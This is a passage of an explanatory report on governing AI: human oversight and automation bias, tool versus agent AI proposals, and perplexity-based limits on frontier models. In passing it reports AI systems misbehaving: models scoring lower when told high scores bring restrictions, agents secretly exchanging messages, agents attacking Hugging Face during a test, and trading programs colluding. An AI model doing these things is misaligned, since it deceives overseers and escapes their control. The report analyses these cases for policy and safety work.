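Two provisions cover changes to a tool or its use after testing. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. For example, a hospital that bought a general chatbot for office work and began using it to decide which emergency patients to see first would have to meet the same requirements as a company selling a triage system. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't trigger a new one. The FDA's change control plans work in much the same way.

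The first provision seems to be the strongest legal protection against scope creep in any of these schemes, because it makes the person who extends a tool beyond its intended use responsible for the result. It will have no effect for another year, and after that it will still depend on somebody noticing that a tool is being used outside its intended scope.

### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

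Nearly every scheme relies on a person checking the tool's output. Morrison Foerster distinguishes two arrangements in the OCC's framework. A human in the loop approves each output before anyone acts on it, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. Either arrangement works only if the person notices when the system is wrong.

Experiments give good reason to doubt this. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

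| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Almost a third of the suggestions were false, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and people may well be less alert with a tool that is nearly always right. On the other hand, choosing a category on a scale is a finer judgement than deciding whether to call a woman back, so the figures may exaggerate how many cancers radiologists would miss because of such a tool.

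Explaining a model's answer may not help a reviewer catch its errors. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US hospital clinicians made diagnoses from written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. Advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the model highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in patients over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighting, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses was too small to rule out chance. Many of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but this didn't reliably stop clinicians from following the advice.

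Some arithmetic shows how much this weakens a second check. Suppose a tool misses 10 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 2 of the 100. If the radiologist accepts 60% of the tool's wrong all-clears, both will miss 6. A hospital that multiplied the two error rates together would expect a system three times as good as the one it had. (These figures are invented.)

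People don't always defer to AI. In the Swedish trial, radiologists overruled most of the program's highest-risk flags, perhaps partly because they looked at each image before displaying the program's marks. Rejecting a visible mark on healthy tissue is also easier than finding a tumour the program missed.

Adding a person does not always improve on the tool. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen results when the AI was better. A hospital with an excellent tool may therefore get slightly worse decisions by having people overrule it. It might still want people there to spot patients the tool was not meant for, such as a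 child whose data reached an alert for adults, and to take responsibility for the decision.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are checking the tool's output. It can ask them to record their own judgement before they see the tool's, and count how often they disagree with it. A rate near zero suggests that nobody is checking. It can also add known mistakes to the workload, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans. A hospital would have to remove these mistakes before they affected a patient, but it could directly measure whether reviewers catch them, which most rules on human oversight assume.

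### Old tools with new jobs

Scope creep usually happens because a score already exists and is easy for someone with a similar problem to use. It rarely involves a decision to ignore the rules. COMPAS, for example, is a US program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge saw a high COMPAS score for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge rejected a plea deal for a year in the county jail and imposed two years in state prison. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, the program's creator, Tim Brennan, later testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that from the start without COMPAS.

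COMPAS could predict reoffending accurately and still be unsuitable for sentencing. A high score may be a good reason to offer somebody drug treatment, but it doesn't show how much punishment they deserve. Testing the tool more thoroughly for its original use wouldn't have caught this problem, which is why SR 26-2 calls for banks to analyse each new use separately.

The software in a purpose-built tool limits what it can be used for. Software built only to read mammograms can't summarise a patient's history. If a product contains a general-purpose model, it already has that ability, and only the developer's instructions and filters stop users from reaching it. The developer may need only one new sentence in the instructions to add a task.

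### A general-purpose model behind a narrow interface

How narrow such a product is depends on what it can output. If the software accepts only a scan and returns only "fracture" or "no fracture", testers can measure its errors as they would for any other tool. If it writes free text and only its instructions limit it to fractures, a determined or confused user may get it to discuss anything. Innolitics advises developers to restrict both inputs and outputs so that nobody can use a cleared device as a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

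One design uses the general-purpose model only to talk with the patient, while a fixed protocol chooses the treatment. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as working this way. The model could still mishear or misreport what the patient said, so testers also need to check that step, but they have a single, well-defined test: whether the protocol received the right facts.

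The model's supplier can unintentionally undo this work by updating the model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which had the same name. The share of answers to programming problems that would run directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person could ignore the marks, but a product that passed the answer straight to another program would have stopped working, even if the company that sold it had changed nothing.

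That failure was at least obvious. A new version might instead become slightly more reassuring about chest pain without producing an error message. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should handle changes made by the model's developer, but does not answer the question.

Device makers can already require suppliers by contract to keep a named version available and give notice before withdrawing it. They can also rerun a fixed set of cases every night, as Innolitics has proposed. With 500 cases, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would mean about 20 errors instead of 10, enough to prompt a closer look the next morning. The set has to stay private, because a model trained on the cases may pass them without having improved.

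A fixed version can't stay in use forever, because suppliers retire old models and an old model may have security faults that only an update will fix. When the version changes, the manufacturer has to repeat its tests and the hospital has to repeat at least part of its silent trial. A company that can't afford to do this for every new model its supplier releases would be better off with a smaller model that it controls, even if that model scored slightly lower at purchase.

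## Could society rely on narrow AI instead of highly capable general systems?

A society that allowed only narrow AI could still use it to read mammograms and detect fraud, and would probably still get many new medicines, but it would have to give up chatbots. The best-known alternatives to highly capable general systems are less strict, and allow AI with broad abilities as long as people make the important decisions. The main doubt is whether that arrangement could last, because AI that acts for itself is often faster and more useful than AI that waits for approval.

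### Tools, services and gates

The phrase "tool AI" became well known through *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of an AI safety charity by the co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would best achieve a given aim. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually keep the calculation and leave out the step that carries out the action.

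The tool he had in mind could be general, a "tool-AGI" that could advise on almost anything. He expected it to be much safer than an agent because it would have no goal that it could advance by tricking the user. He didn't propose banning agents. When people objected that somebody would build one anyway to gain power, he replied that the remedy was security measures to stop them from launching it.

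The post *Tools want to become agents* points out a gap in this approach. The AI is itself one of the resources available to the person asking for advice, so the best plan may be to let the AI take over. The person could refuse, but might not if the plan looked good.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services instead of a single all-purpose machine. One service might translate documents and another might design engines, while others would develop new services as people needed them. Together they could eventually cover nearly every task, including AI research, without one agent in charge of everything. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, and told an audience at EA Global (2018) that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

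In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It includes no bans, and its services can supply agents among other products.

Aguirre's proposal is the only one of the three that depends on law. He would close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his chapter for Keep The Future Human, he adds that any autonomous system should come with a guarantee limiting what it can do. The guarantee would consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Testing alone could rarely justify a very low probability, which is partly why he hopes for mathematical proofs.

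| Proposal | Permits | Forbids or discourages | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Broad AI that calculates and explains | Letting it carry out its own plans | Programmers' choices and security measures |
| Drexler's services | Services for any task, including limited agents | Nothing outright, but he sees no need for all-purpose agents | The interests of developers and customers |
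| Aguirre's gates | Narrow systems, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems no better than people | Systems strong in all three properties | Law, including limits on computing power |

### What people would gain and lose

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He argues in Keep The Future Human that we don't need an artificial physicist to do better nuclear physics, because we already have physicists who could use better tools.

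Medicine offers some support for relying on narrow AI. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had trained a model on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop bacteria from growing. Without training in other subjects, the model identified halicin, a compound that worked against some highly resistant bacteria in mice.

Once a molecule is found, it still has to go through human trials and approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new medicine takes 12 years, with 5 in the laboratory and 7 in trials and approval. If narrow tools halve the laboratory time, the total falls to 9.5 years. If a general system cuts the laboratory time to six months, the total falls to 7.5 years. The general system makes the laboratory work ten times as fast as before but saves only two years more than the narrow tools, because patients still have to take the drug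 and researchers still have to wait for the results.

A general system might do more by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would produce twice as many new medicines from the same number of trials. Nobody knows whether that would take broad intelligence or just better narrow tools for predicting side effects.

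Narrow tools would be a poor substitute where there are many different problems and few examples of each. There are roughly 7,000 rare diseases, and many have too few patients for anyone to train and test a separate tool. Microsoft's diagnostic system did well on very hard cases partly because it could consider diseases from every branch of medicine. Patients with unusual diseases would probably lose the most if only narrow tools were allowed. Even Leitão Filho and colleagues, who argue for specialised models in safety-critical work, want them to exist alongside general ones.

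Society would give up less under Aguirre's rules, because a doctor could still consult a general system that only answered questions. People would mainly lose the speed of expert agents that ran whole research projects themselves. Whether slower research is worthwhile depends on the risk it avoids.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs because agents are both more useful and more intelligent.

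The first argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. This bottleneck gets worse as AI improves. Suppose software takes 9 hours to do a job and a person takes 1 hour to check it. Skipping the check saves 10% of the time. If new software does the job in 6 minutes, the check takes up 91% of the total time, and a rival that skips it will be 11 times as fast.

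Customers also often want a result more than advice. Gwern notes that people who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination, not to get good directions. The person may also eventually stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opponent's human partner, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

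The less obvious argument, about intelligence, starts with an agent's ability to choose what to learn from. For example, a system comparing treatments can assign more patients to the ones it is least sure about, and so learn more than a fixed-group trial with the same number of patients. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by reporting its answer and taking no other action. So with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

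This seems right, but Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. Some of the essay's examples are neural networks that choose which part of an image to focus on. A system that reads mammograms could do that and still only be able to produce a score. So the case that choice improves learning is much stronger than the case that the finished product has to be free to act in the world.

### The record since then

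General-purpose models have mostly developed as Gwern predicted. Developers began with chatbots, then gave the same models tools and let them work alone for longer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says companies do this because users want it and it makes business sense.

There is also some evidence for the claim about intelligence. Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and learns from feedback on its results. After pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text. Once finished, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Reinforcement learning evidently helped a lot. But o1 could use what it had learned just to answer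 questions, so this doesn't show that a capable model must also act on its own.

The evidence from narrow AI is more mixed. Waymo's cars fit the prediction well because they replaced the driver instead of giving better directions, but they remain narrow. Radiologists still read mammograms, and the Bank of England found that financial firms mostly kept advanced AI out of core lending and trading decisions because it was too unpredictable. Competition seems to push AI towards autonomy where mistakes do little harm or a company can prove the AI is safe, and much less where a mistake could ruin the company.

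Drexler also argues that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions. The small delay that human review adds to such decisions supports his argument. A trading firm can't wait a day to approve an order, but if planning a factory takes 100 days, giving the directors a day to review the plan adds only 1%. The danger is that many small decisions that nobody considers strategic can together have a strategic effect.

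Governments can also change what competition rewards. A drug company gains nothing by skipping trials if it can't sell the drug without them. This is harder between countries, because a government may fear that a rival will build the agents it has banned. Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that a race between the US and China would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". That is a good reason not to race if the winner would lose control, but a government that doubts it would lose control will probably keep racing.

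### When narrow services work together

Suppose a hospital uses one narrow tool to read scans, another to choose drugs and a third to book operations. If software passes each tool's result to the next, a patient could go from a scan to surgery without a person approving any of the decisions. The combined system would have more autonomy and a wider scope than any of the tools.

Drexler replies that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent with one overall goal. Each service has a limited task, and some can check the others. He considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. But he accepts that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging, and that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

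In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre recommends combining several AI components and ordinary programs in ways that people can monitor. No component would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. The connections between components would be the natural place for controls, because an inspector could see what each one passed to the next.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit either reply well. The trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied were very simple and couldn't communicate, yet they learned to keep one another's profits high. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. But those agents were copies of general-purpose models. A collection of differently built narrow tools would have far fewer ways to cooperate, since a program that reads scans, for example, can't send messages to a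 booking system unless someone has given it a way to do so.

Ordinary errors would build up too. If a job passes through 20 services and each independently handles its step correctly 99% of the time, the whole job comes out right only about 82% of the time.

A system built from narrow services also needs a way to decide which service to use. In many current agents, a general-purpose model makes the plan and calls specialised tools to carry out parts of it. That model could pursue an unintended goal through the tools, even if each tool is as narrow as Drexler hoped. Replacing the model with a fixed procedure or a human planner would keep the system closer to Aguirre's idea but make it somewhat less flexible.

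### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its knowledge would be general, but it would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

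Chatbots learn to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people or automatic graders reward. Bengio's team worries that this can teach a model to pursue goals or to please its users. Scientist AI would instead treat a person's words as evidence to explain. If a company said its drug was safe, the system would have to consider whether the company was mistaken or lying.

Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out the step in which an AI acts on its calculations. Bengio's team also wants to keep goals out of the calculations themselves, because a general system might learn its own goals in training and slant its advice to serve them.

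Scientist AI could help researchers form and test hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking any action whose probability exceeds a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would have about a 31% chance of causing at least one disaster in a year.

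The proposal has weak points. Someone could turn the system into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and automatically carrying out the answer. The system may also learn more slowly than an agent that runs its own experiments, although people could run the experiments it suggests. Developers would also need to show that a very capable system has no hidden goals.

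Still, Scientist AI makes a good case that autonomy matters more than breadth for loss of control. A system that knows a great deal about hospitals but only answers questions can't rearrange a waiting list or delete its records. A system's knowledge matters much more for misuse, because a person who wanted to make a biological weapon could benefit from a system that answered every question honestly and never acted.

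### Where to draw a line

A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips. The EU already uses computing power to decide which developers have extra duties. A limit would also not affect most narrow tools, since many of the best ones need far less computing power than leading general models.

But computing power is becoming a worse guide to ability. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that the same computing power produces different amounts of ability depending on the kind of training, and that reasoning training is the clearest example. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several countries largely assume that progress comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Better methods also make a fixed cap on computing power less effective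 over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could reach that ability with 1/32 as much after five years.

Limiting AI to permitted uses works well for a tool with one defined job. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using its agents for a legitimate purpose, a cybersecurity test.

Limits on autonomy address the danger most directly. A regulator could require human approval before a system spends money, changes permissions or contacts an outside computer. However, a developer can turn an approved chatbot into an agent by adding software, and staff who receive hundreds of approval requests a day may approve them all.

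The remaining option is to measure what a system can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested doing this partly with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. At 50%, the perplexity is 2, so lower is better. The exponent is called the loss.

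Pachocki published the results of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity therefore fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

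Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their proposal would slow the development of general systems without abandoning it.

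Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. Second, it can rank models incorrectly. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 for overall ability, compared with o3's 149, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Third, developers could raise a model's measured loss without weakening the model.

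Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

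These extra measures are closer to the danger, but a model can distort them. In earlier experiments, some models scored lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to manipulate, although a developer can do so easily. It makes sense to use both kinds of measure and have outsiders choose the test text. A low perplexity means little on its own, since Leitão Filho and colleagues' tiny model for analysing beams reached 1.08 in its own field and can do nothing else.

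*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, AI abilities could jump. They support the proposal anyway, because a temporary delay still gives people time to prepare and companies could improve a flawed standard later. They want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies are complying, but Pachocki's post doesn't name one.
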